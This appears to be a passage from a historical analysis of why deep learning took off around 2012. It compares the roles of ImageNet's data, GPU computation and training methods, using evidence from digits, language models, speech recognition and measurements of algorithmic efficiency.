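LeNet-1 is essentially the pruned network of 1989. It did better than Karpathy's version trained with 1989 methods on 50,000 images, which had an error of 2.74% and nearly four times as many weights. The comparison is inexact because the designs and test sets differ, but it suggests that his baseline was weaker than what the original researchers could achieve with old methods, perhaps because he used a simpler training procedure and had to guess at some details. If so, his experiment makes the later methods look somewhat better than they were.

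LeNet-5's error rate of 0.95% is slightly lower than Karpathy's best result of 1.25%, although he tested on so few images that the difference could be due to chance. LeNet-5 had neither ReLUs nor dropout, which suggests that on digits, a larger network and higher-resolution images could make up for their absence.

LeCun and colleagues were explicit about why they had not built LeNet-5 earlier. In 1989, they wrote, a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, so they did not even consider it. The arithmetic supports them. LeNet-5 has about 345,000 connections, and 20 passes through 60,000 images come to

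$$345{,}000\times 6\times 60{,}000\times 20\approx 2.5\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This training would have taken about six weeks at the speed at which the pruned network trained in 1989. By 1998 it took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. LeNet-1 and AlexNet also trained in under a week on the machines of their day. Researchers apparently chose networks they could train in a few days, and faster machines let them train larger ones.

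The 1998 paper credits recent progress in handwriting recognition to cheap, fast machines, large databases and powerful learning techniques. People later credited the same three factors for AlexNet. Digit recognition already had enough of all three 14 years earlier because it needs far less of each.

### A language model from 2003

Karpathy pointed out that many later inventions help only in much larger networks, so testing them on a network with 9,760 weights cannot show their value. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, rebuilt a model that Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 at a scale where those inventions do matter. The model predicts the next word of a text from the previous five. They trained it on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words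 the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Version | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32 million | 216.0 |
| Same design, much wider | 221 million | 128.2 |
| One layer, later methods, longer input | 123 million | 52.8 |
| 16 layers, later methods, longer input | 148 million | 31.7 |
| The same without residual connections | 148 million | 660.0 |
| The same with plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 148 million | 418.5 |
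| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, widening the old design gave about 27% of the improvement from 216.0 to 31.7. The later methods and longer input gave 46%, and going from one layer to 16 gave the remaining 27%. The 46% reflects both better methods and more computation, since Sun and Iyyer say that hardware had limited the original model to five words of input, while modern GPUs let them try as many as 50. Even on those GPUs, the 16-layer model fit in memory only because they used two later techniques for handling a large vocabulary.

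A faster computer alone would not have made the 16-layer model work in 2003, because the model also depended on later methods. One of these was residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Sun and Iyyer removed them, the model did three times worse than the small 2003 original. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent was nearly as bad, although more tuning might have made either version work. In the digit network, by contrast, switching to AdamW made a difference of less than one percentage point.

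In 2012, AlexNet trained eight layers without residual connections or Adam, both of which appeared later. Their absence therefore cannot explain why deep learning had not succeeded before AlexNet, though they can help explain why networks kept improving after it.

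## Evidence on the amount of labeled data

In the digit experiment, training the 1989 network on seven times as many images removed about a third of its errors. Data mattered much more for a network as large as AlexNet, which easily beat hand-designed features when trained on 1.2 million photographs. A very similar network trained on a few thousand lost to them badly. This is strong evidence that AlexNet needed a dataset like ImageNet, but it does not show that ImageNet was the last requirement to be met.

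### Why a large network memorizes a small dataset

When the labels are few and the weights are many, a huge number of different weight settings will give the right labels for the training images, and most of them rely on accidental details of particular photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the problem in bits. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the contest's training labels carried

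$$1.2\times10^6\times\log_2 1000\approx1.2\times10^7\ \text{bits}$$

for 60 million weights, or a fifth of a bit per weight. They found that this was too little to prevent considerable overfitting. On Caltech-101, the collection that Li built as a doctoral student, researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 images from each of 101 categories. Even 30 images per category provide only about 20,000 bits, or one bit for every 3,000 of AlexNet's weights.

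Experiments with larger networks show the same problem at the scale of ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, rebuilt AlexNet and matched its error to within 0.1 points. They then doubled the width of two fully connected layers, which more than doubled the total number of weights. Top-1 error on the training images fell from 35.1% to 26.8%, but error on new images fell only from 40.5% to 40.0%, so nearly all of the improvement on the training images was memorization. In a modified network with larger convolutional layers, the same change raised the error on new images from 37.5% to 38.3%. ImageNet's 1.2 million images were therefore already too few for networks only somewhat larger than AlexNet.

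### The datasets before ImageNet

| Dataset | Year | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | 9,144 | 101 |
| LabelMe | 2005 | about 30,000 | about 200 |
| Caltech-256 | 2007 | 30,607 | 256 |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million | about 80,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 for training | 10 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2010 edition | 19,737 | 20 |
| ImageNet, first release | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
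| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1.26 million for training | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, full version | 2010 | 14.2 million | 21,841 |

Some of these sizes vary by source. Krizhevsky and colleagues report hundreds of thousands of images in LabelMe and over 15 million in ImageNet.

Tiny Images was larger than ImageNet and came out a year earlier, so a lack of images was not the whole problem. Its creators sent every noun in a large dictionary database to image search engines and kept the results without checking them. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the ImageNet dataset, reports that only 10–25% of the pictures in a typical Tiny Images category were likely to be correct. That would still be 8 to 20 million correct pictures, but nobody knew which ones. The pictures were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so each had about a fiftieth as many pixels as an AlexNet input. CIFAR-10's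 images are the same size, but people had checked their labels.

### Building ImageNet

Li joined Princeton in January 2007 and set out to build a dataset covering every kind of object that people commonly encounter. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told her a few months later that she had taken the idea "way too far". She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and has around 80,000 groups of nouns.

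Deng and colleagues then searched for photographs of each category on several web search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so they also searched for longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category. Only about 10% of image search results were accurate, so people had to check them.

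In *Where have we been?* (2017), the slides for a talk, Li and her doctoral student Jia Deng describe three attempts at the checking. They began with undergraduates. For 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three checks per candidate and two checks per second, the work would take one person

$$\frac{40{,}000\times10{,}000\times3}{2}=6\times10^8\ \text{seconds}\approx 19\ \text{years}$$

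without sleep. They next considered having software do part of the sorting, but objected that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of the time. The third attempt used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and the labeling ran from July 2008 to April 2010.

Workers make mistakes and disagree about difficult categories, so several of them voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the category. The team first had at least ten people vote on each image in a small sample, then used the results to estimate how reliable fewer votes would be. Two votes in favor and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the probability that it belonged to the category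 passed a set threshold.

A separate group of people checked a sample of the finished categories and judged 99.7% of the images correctly labeled. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) found the same accuracy for the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, with 5 errors in 1,500 test images.

Deng and colleagues do not say what the labeling cost. Li writes in her memoir that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". The 19-year estimate comes to about 167,000 hours of work. The finished dataset had a little over half as many categories as planned, so at an illustrative $5 an hour, the labeling would have cost around $450,000.

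### Whether the data could have come earlier

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that collecting millions of labeled images had "only recently become possible". Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was the newest of the tools used to build ImageNet. WordNet dates from about 1990, and Li had already used Google's image search to collect Caltech-101, so neither was the obstacle. With two years of labeling on Mechanical Turk, the full ImageNet could have been ready by about 2008.

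AlexNet's five main networks, however, used only the 1,000 contest categories. By the same arithmetic, checking the candidates for those would take

$$\frac{1{,}000\times10{,}000\times3}{2}=1.5\times10^7\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 4,200 hours. Mechanical Turk workers averaged closer to 50 images a minute, which raises the total to 10,000 hours. Twenty students working ten hours a week could have done this in five months to a year, so a contest-sized dataset did not require Mechanical Turk. Researchers also had another source of cheap labels. In the ESP game, described in a 2004 paper, pairs of players labeled pictures for fun. The game reportedly produced labels for millions of images, but only 60,000 were public.

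It is harder to say when the web had enough photographs. If one search result in ten is right, finding a thousand good pictures of a whippet takes ten thousand candidates. Even in 2009, about a fifth of ImageNet's categories had very few images, in some cases because there were few on the web. Flickr did not open until 2004, though it held more than 3 billion photographs by 2009. A contest-sized dataset was therefore probably possible by about 2006, roughly three years before ImageNet's first release. Few researchers at the time thought such a large dataset would be worth the effort.

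### Training on fewer images

Zeiler and Fergus tested two copies of their modified AlexNet on Caltech-101. They trained one from random weights on the Caltech images alone. They trained the other on ImageNet, froze its first seven layers, and used the Caltech images only to train a new final layer. The table gives the share of test images each copy classified correctly.

| Method | 15 images per category | 30 images per category |
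|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on Caltech-101 | 22.8% | 46.5% |
| Hand-designed features | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Network trained first on ImageNet | 83.8% | 86.5% |

Zeiler and Fergus found 44 images that appeared in both Caltech-101 and ImageNet and removed them from ImageNet before training, so duplicates do not explain the gain from pretraining. On the larger Caltech-256, the ImageNet-trained network needed six images per category to beat the best earlier method, which used 60.

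The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm of small datasets, because Zeiler and Fergus did not shrink the network to suit the smaller dataset. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues reported good results on Caltech-101 with a much smaller convolutional network, even when some of its filters were random. Still, the table helps explain why vision researchers ignored large neural networks in the 2000s. Anyone who had built AlexNet in 2008 and tested it on Caltech-101 would have found it nearly 40 points worse than hand-designed features, and would reasonably have given up. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their results cast doubt on the value of benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 training images.

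In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues kept the thousand categories of the ImageNet contest but limited the number of images in each. They trained a close copy of AlexNet on a shortened schedule.

| Most images per category | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,300 (the full set) | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% |
| 750 | 51.5% |
| 500 | 47.6% |
| 250 | 38.4% |
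| 100 | 0.1% |

The last figure is no better than guessing, but training had failed to converge, probably because of the settings used. *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation* (2016) reports training AlexNet from random weights on far fewer images. The network's top-5 accuracy was 7.7% with 5 images per category and 28.8% with 40, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

Yosinski and colleagues' network lost 7.6 points of accuracy when trained on 500 images per category instead of 1,300. AlexNet beat the best hand-designed features by 8.2 points on the 2010 images, so with half a million training images it would probably have done little better than those features did with the full set. The older methods would also have lost accuracy with less data, so AlexNet might still have won a contest of that size, but by a smaller margin.

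These losses occurred even though the network used dropout and most of AlexNet's data augmentation, so altered copies of photographs could not replace most of the real ones.

The amount of labeled data needed also depends on the task. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but that is 5,000 for each of its ten categories, and Krizhevsky's small network classified 89% of its test images correctly. Convolutional networks needed far more images to distinguish a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog, in full-size photographs than to do well on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

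### Training on more images

AlexNet had little to gain from a larger dataset. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy was only 1.1 points higher with 1,300 images per category than with 1,000, and they inferred that much more data would not help significantly. When Krizhevsky and colleagues pretrained a network on all of ImageNet, its top-5 error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% without pretraining, and part of that improvement may have come from an extra layer in the pretrained network.

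Google had a much larger collection. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used JFT-300M, a private set of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team trained ResNet-101, a network with 101 layers, on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set. They then adapted each version to finding and outlining objects in photographs. Performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images $N$:

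$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log N,$$

so each tenfold increase in data added about the same amount. Training on the full set took two months on 50 GPUs, even with only four passes through the images.

Adding JFT-300M raised ResNet-101's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. That is a gain of 1.7 points from about 250 times as many images, or roughly 0.2 points per doubling. For AlexNet, doubling the images per category from 250 to 500 had added 9.1 points, and doubling them again to 1,000 had added another 6.5. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and most of the extra images had noisy labels from other categories. Sun and colleagues also thought that better training settings would have shown a larger benefit. But the difference is big enough to suggest that ImageNet was roughly the size at which more labels stopped being the most valuable addition.

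Larger networks gained more from the extra data. In object detection, JFT-300M improved a 152-layer network by 3 points and a 50-layer one by 1.9. An earlier group had trained on up to 100 million Flickr photographs and seen performance level off. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to the group's use of AlexNet and another older network.

The largest dataset in common use stayed at about a million images for five years after AlexNet, while GPUs got faster and networks got bigger. During that time the best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 15.3% to about 3%, so most of that progress came from computation and methods. Datasets eventually grew again, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes training on a version of Google's collection with nearly 3 billion images.

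### Getting by with less data

Researchers have since learned to train on far fewer photographs. From 2020 to 2022, the VIPriors workshop ran a contest that used 50 training images and 50 validation images from each ImageNet category and banned outside data. According to *2nd Place Solution for ICCV 2021 VIPriors Image Classification Challenge* (2022), entrants could combine the two sets for their final training. This gave them 100,000 images, about 8% of the number used to train AlexNet.

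*A Strong Baseline for the VIPriors Data-Efficient Image Classification Challenge* (Barz, Brigato and colleagues, 2021) used only standard techniques. A single network reached a top-1 accuracy of 61.2%, slightly better than the 59.3% that a single AlexNet achieved on the 2012 validation images. Combining 20 networks and averaging over 30 versions of each test image raised the accuracy to 69.7%. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry over the contest's three years reached 78.7% by combining five types of model. The successful entries relied on large combinations of networks and heavy augmentation, and few used new forms of prior knowledge. These entries still did much worse than the best models trained on all of ImageNet.

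So by 2021 a network could match AlexNet with a twelfth of the images, but it needed more computation to do so. Barz and colleagues made 400 passes through their 100,000 images with ResNeXt-101, which in its smaller standard form takes about 8 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Training one network therefore took about

$$10^5\times400\times8\times10^9\times2\times3\approx1.9\times10^{18}\ \text{FLOP},$$

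four times AlexNet's total. The team also tried 200 combinations of settings beforehand. This tuning mattered, because the organizers' own baseline, which used untuned settings, scored only 31.2%.

More data still helped with these methods. Barz and colleagues found that going from 50 to 100 images per category added 10 points, more than any other change they measured. Training for twice as long added half a point.

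This weakens the claim that AlexNet's level of accuracy inherently requires a million labels, but it is poor evidence about 2012 because it relies on later techniques. ResNeXt-101 uses residual connections and batch normalization, both from 2015, and the augmentation method, RandAugment, dates from 2020. Without the full ImageNet to test such techniques on, researchers might have taken much longer to find them.

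### Whether data set the date

In the epilogue to their 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". The failures on small datasets support the claim that it was essential, at least for the methods of 2012, but not the implication of "missing" that everything else was already in place. This is because a large network would have failed on Caltech-101 in 2008 whether or not it was practical to train one on a million images.

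The ImageNet contest's training set came out in 2010, at about the same time as affordable computation and slightly before the newest methods, so data was not the last of the three to arrive. Entrants in the 2010 and 2011 contests already had over a million labeled images and made little progress with them, so a lack of data cannot explain the last two years of the delay.

Even if Li's team had finished a contest-sized dataset in 2006, hardly anyone could have trained AlexNet on it before 2009, so the breakthrough could have come at most about three years sooner. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the first researchers to try would have lacked some of AlexNet's methods.

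Without ImageNet, deep learning's success could have come considerably later. The largest alternative in Li and Deng's comparison is SUN, a 2010 collection of 131,000 images. COCO, which Russakovsky and colleagues expected to become another important benchmark, appeared in 2014 with 328,000 images in 91 categories. Yosinski and colleagues' network reached only 38.4% accuracy with 250,000 ImageNet photographs. University researchers might therefore have had to wait until 2014 or later for public data that could show a large network's advantage as clearly. Google might have had such data sooner, since it could build labeled datasets from its image search data.

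## Historical cases in which only some ingredients had changed

Around 2010, several research groups had some of the new ingredients but not others, which allows a rough test of the competing explanations. Vision researchers had ImageNet's photographs but kept their older methods. A Swiss laboratory used new graphics cards to run an old algorithm on an old set of handwritten digits. Speech researchers tried deep networks on recordings that were about 20 years old.

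### New photographs with older methods

From 2010 on, every team in the ImageNet contest had about 1.2 million labeled photographs. AlexNet's rivals mostly used them to train systems like Oxford's 2012 entry, which the official ImageNet results describe. It worked in three steps:

1. Describe many small patches of the photograph with fixed formulas. The most popular, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction.
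2. Combine all the patches into one long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector.
3. For each category, multiply every number in the list by a learned weight and add up the results. The categories with the highest totals are the system's guesses.

A Fisher vector records how a photograph's patches differ from typical ones. The typical patches come from a mixture of $K$ bell curves (Gaussians) fitted in advance, with means $\mu_k$, spreads $\sigma_k$ and shares $a_k$. If $x_i$ is the description of patch $i$ and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that it belongs to Gaussian $k$, then the first half of the vector consists of

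$$u_k=\frac{1}{N\sqrt{a_k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_{ik}\,\frac{x_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The second half does the same for the spread of the patches. Oxford used 1,024 Gaussians and made two vectors per photograph, one for shape and one for color, with about 135,000 numbers each. With 1,000 categories, the final step had

$$2\times135{,}000\times1{,}000=2.7\times10^{8}$$

learned weights, 4.5 times as many as AlexNet. A joint entry from Xerox and INRIA used about a million numbers per photograph, and therefore a billion weights. So AlexNet's rivals had plenty of weights to learn, but all of them were in a single layer on top of features that the labels could not improve.

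| Year | Best entry with hand-designed features | Top-5 error | Next best such entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | Xerox, 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Amsterdam, 31.0% |
| 2012 | Tokyo | 26.2% | Oxford, 27.0% |

The 2011 winner used compressed Fisher vectors, according to ImageNet (2011). The best error rate with these methods fell by two points in two years. AlexNet then reached an error rate of 16.4% using only the contest's own images, almost ten points lower than the Tokyo entry. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that it also reached 17.0% on the 2010 images, 11 points lower than that year's winner.

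The table may understate how much the older methods improved. The organizers changed some of the categories each year, although Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the number of images and categories stayed the same. The Xerox and INRIA team reported that better training made its 2012 results on the validation images about 2% better than those of Xerox's 2011 approach. Yet its test error was 27.1%, 1.3 points higher than Xerox's in 2011. The 2012 categories may therefore have been about three points harder.

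Even so, the older methods seem to have been approaching a limit. In 2012 the top three teams behind AlexNet were within a percentage point of each other. Tokyo's four entries that year combined its features in different ways, and all had error rates between 26.2% and 27.0%. Tokyo's best error rate had fallen from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, but it was mostly catching up with the leaders.

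The older methods did benefit from more data and from longer descriptions, which represent each photograph with more numbers. The Xerox team reported in its 2010 contest slides (XRCE, 2010) that adding photographs from Flickr raised its score on the PASCAL VOC benchmark from 61.2 to 68.3. In the 2012 contest, the Xerox and INRIA team lowered its error from 33.4% to 27.1% by describing each photograph with a million numbers instead of 64,000. Longer descriptions also need more memory and computation. The Oxford team had to compress its descriptions, which would otherwise have filled about 1.3 terabytes.

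Without a suitable method, a large dataset was of little use. In ImageNet's published 2010 results, an MIT team's simple linear classifier, trained on 600,000 images, had an error of 73.1%. The only entry whose description mentions a neural network finished last, and it used the network only to shorten a list of hand-designed features. GPUs did not greatly improve the older methods either. The Amsterdam team used a GPU to train the classifier for its 2011 object-locating entry, and the team's classification error that year was 31.0%. This is weak evidence, however, since the GPU handled only the last stage of the system.

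The results after AlexNet are more informative, because the contest's images have not changed since 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks. From 2012 to 2013, Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2% and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. Their data was the same and the available chips were at most a year newer, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the method, including moving the work to GPUs. Both laboratories could probably have done much the same in 2012 if they had known it would work. By 2013 they could also use the Toronto team's published code, whereas Krizhevsky had no such help.

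### Old digits on new chips

In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues trained plain tanh networks on the MNIST digits. Unlike the vision teams, they used both old data and an old algorithm, with the graphics card as the new ingredient. The table gives results for all five networks, and its last column applies the card's 40-fold speedup to the reported training times.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error | Time on the GPU | Time on a processor |
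|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

The best network beat the previous record by only four digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. In 2003, Simard and colleagues had reached an error of 0.70% with a fully connected network that had a single hidden layer of 800 neurons. Seven years later, the same basic algorithm halved that error with about 19 times as many weights. The difference of 35 digits is too large to be chance.

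Cireşan and colleagues explained their success by the number of layers and neurons, the distorted training images, and the graphics card. One reason they gave for why nobody had already published such an experiment was that deep networks of this type had not seemed to work better than shallow ones. Another was that computers had been too slow. When researchers first tested fully connected networks on MNIST, in the 1990s, processor cores were at least 20 times slower than in 2010, so the best network would have taken more than ten years to train. Even a 2010 processor could not have matched the graphics card through better programming, because its instructions for doing several calculations at once would have made training at most four times faster.

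They also wrote that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. The low end of that range matches the rate that Schmidhuber, one of the four, gave in his 2022 history.

The distortions make this a less pure test of hardware, because the graphics card also made it practical to train on far more examples. Training took more than $10^{15}$ individual weight updates, which for the network with 12.1 million weights means at least 80 million distorted digits.

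Assuming six operations per weight update, the run used roughly 1–3% as much computation as AlexNet. Recognizing digits therefore took far less computation than recognizing photographs, which helps explain why deep networks succeeded on digits two years sooner.

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues lowered the error to 0.31% by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011). The laboratory also trained convolutional networks on GPUs in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that AlexNet's division across two GPUs somewhat resembled the "columnar" design of those networks, except that AlexNet's two halves exchanged information. However, the laboratory does not appear among the entrants to the ImageNet contests of 2010 to 2012.

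### Old recordings with deep networks

In speech recognition, deep networks beat the established systems on recordings made long before 2012. In those systems, a hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of short states, such as the beginning or middle of a sound, and handled the timing. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each state fitted a brief slice of the recording.

Researchers kept the Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. The network takes several neighboring slices of sound $x$ and gives the probability of each state $s$, but the Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. The conversion is

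$$p(x\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(s)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(s\mid x)}{p(s)},$$

since $p(x)$ is the same for every state. So the program simply divides the network's output by how common each state is in the training data.

By 2012, the idea of using neural networks for acoustic modeling was about 20 years old. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reports that the early versions had only one hidden layer and did not improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to displace them. Neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data.

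Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton revived the approach in Toronto in 2009. They tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences from the 1980s. Systems are scored by the share of basic speech sounds, or phones, they get wrong. Hinton and colleagues list 24.4% for an earlier system that combined several classifiers. Six-layer networks scored 23.4% from random initial weights and 22.4% with pretraining, and an eight-layer network that took less processed sound as input scored 20.7%. But at about the same time, another group achieved a similar improvement by applying the best conventional techniques from larger tasks to TIMIT. The best conventional system in Hinton and colleagues' comparison scored 21.7%, so deep networks led on this test by about one percentage point.

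The lead was much larger on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations from the early 1990s. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5% in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Hinton and colleagues give the intermediate steps, all of which used the same 309 hours of training speech.

| System | Weights | Word error |
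|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice of sound | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighboring slices | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Pretrained network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate training labels | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |

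The most informative comparison is between the networks with one and seven hidden layers. They had the same number of weights, so they needed about the same computation per example, but the deeper one's error rate was 6.1 points lower. Pretraining explains less than one point of that difference, according to Hinton and colleagues, and even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. Most of the rest must have come from depth itself.

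Training either network would have been very slow without a GPU. At the usual 100 slices per second, 309 hours of speech contain about 111 million slices. At the speeds Raina and colleagues measured in 2009 for a network of 45 million weights, one pass through the recordings would have taken about two days on a GPU and almost four months on a CPU. This is a rough estimate because their timings were for learning without labels. Hinton and colleagues also report that GPUs made training 10 to 100 times faster.

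Hinton and colleagues note that researchers could easily spread the training of Gaussian mixtures across many computers, but that doing the same for deep networks was hard. So before 2007, the office clusters available to speech laboratories favored the older method. GPUs gave deep networks suitable parallel hardware.

Deep networks also had lower error rates on four other large tasks. The table gives word error rates, except for Bing, where it gives the share of sentences with an error.

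| Task | Training speech | Deep network | Older system, same data | Older system, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 12.3% | – | 16.0% |

On Switchboard, the older system needed 2,000 hours of speech to match the deep network trained on 309 hours, even though the older system also adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times. Changing the method therefore helped at least as much as using six times as much data. The older systems also labeled each slice of sound by matching the recordings to their transcripts, so the deep networks did not need new human labels.

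Pretraining mattered less than its advocates had expected. On the Bing task, doubling the unlabeled speech used for pretraining raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 69.8%, while doubling the labeled speech raised it to 71.7%. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues wrote that most of the improvement came from using neighboring slices and from having the network predict context-dependent states, which distinguish a sound by the sounds around it. Depth seems to have contributed more than this account implies, because on Switchboard the single-layer network with neighboring slices predicted the same 9,304 context-dependent states and still had an error of 25.7%.

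Researchers reported that training from random weights worked much better than previously thought, given enough labeled data and carefully scaled initial weights. Pretraining may still have affected the timing, because its early success persuaded speech researchers to try deep networks again.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Data | Hardware | Methods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's rivals, 2010–2012 | New: 1.2 million photographs | Varied; at least one team used a GPU | Hand-designed features, improved each year | Best error fell from 28.2% to 26.2% |
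| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | MNIST digits from the 1990s, with new distortions | One gaming GPU | Old: backpropagation and tanh | 0.35% error; previous record 0.39% |
| TIMIT, from 2009 | Recordings from the 1980s | GPUs | Deep networks with pretraining | 20.7% error; best conventional system 21.7% |
| Switchboard, 2011 | Recordings from the early 1990s | GPUs | Deep networks, pretraining, context-dependent states | Error fell from 27.4% to 18.5% |
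| AlexNet, 2012 | The same photographs as its rivals | Two gaming GPUs | Convolution and backpropagation, with ReLUs and dropout | 16.4% error; best rival 26.2% |

Deep networks succeeded on digits, speech and photographs within about three years of one another, although the datasets differed in age by up to two decades. The training methods also differed. Cireşan's group used tanh neurons without pretraining, the speech groups typically used logistic neurons with pretraining, and Krizhevsky used ReLUs and dropout. The clearest common factor was the use of programmable graphics cards. This is good evidence that computation explains why deep learning took off around 2010 rather than in 2000. It also shows that deep learning in general did not need dropout or ReLUs to succeed, even if AlexNet did.

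The successes were not independent, however. Hinton took part in both the TIMIT work and AlexNet, and all the groups worked after the 2006 pretraining papers had renewed interest in deep networks. That interest could explain some of the clustering. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes, so some attempts with GPUs may have failed and left no record.

Hardware alone was not sufficient either. Google's 16,000-core network had about as much computation as AlexNet and plenty of images, but it learned its features without labels and did not lead to a comparable breakthrough. None of these cases shows what the newest training methods could have achieved on old hardware. The closest test is Karpathy's rebuilt 1989 network, which is far too small to answer the question.

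The order of the successes is also consistent with data having mattered. Success on photographs came last, and photo recognition was the only one of these tasks for which a suitable public dataset was new. But AlexNet came two years after the contest images were released, perhaps partly because the groups with the most relevant experience were working on something else. The Swiss laboratory had the GPU code but did not enter the contest, and the vision teams that did enter had spent years improving Fisher vectors.

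## Measurements of how far better methods replace compute

Karpathy's rebuilt digit reader was too small to show how much later training methods could have helped a network like AlexNet on older machines. A more direct test is to keep the photographs and the accuracy target fixed and measure how much computation each new network needs to reach that target. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation than in 2012. With a saving that large, machines from about 2005 could have reached AlexNet's accuracy, but researchers found the methods that produced the saving by experimenting on much faster machines.

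### The compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If $C_{2012}$ is the least compute that reached the target in 2012, and $C_t$ is the least that had reached it by year $t$, then the gain and the halving time in years are

$$G=\frac{C_{2012}}{C_t},\qquad H=\frac{t-2012}{\log_2 G}.$$

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this to ImageNet. They trained public versions of well-known networks on the contest's images and noted when each first matched their copy of AlexNet. The table lists AlexNet and the networks that later set a new record for matching it with the least compute.

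| Network | Year | Passes needed | Multiply-and-add steps per image | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 billion | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 billion | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44 |

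The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the training data than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much compute. But VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

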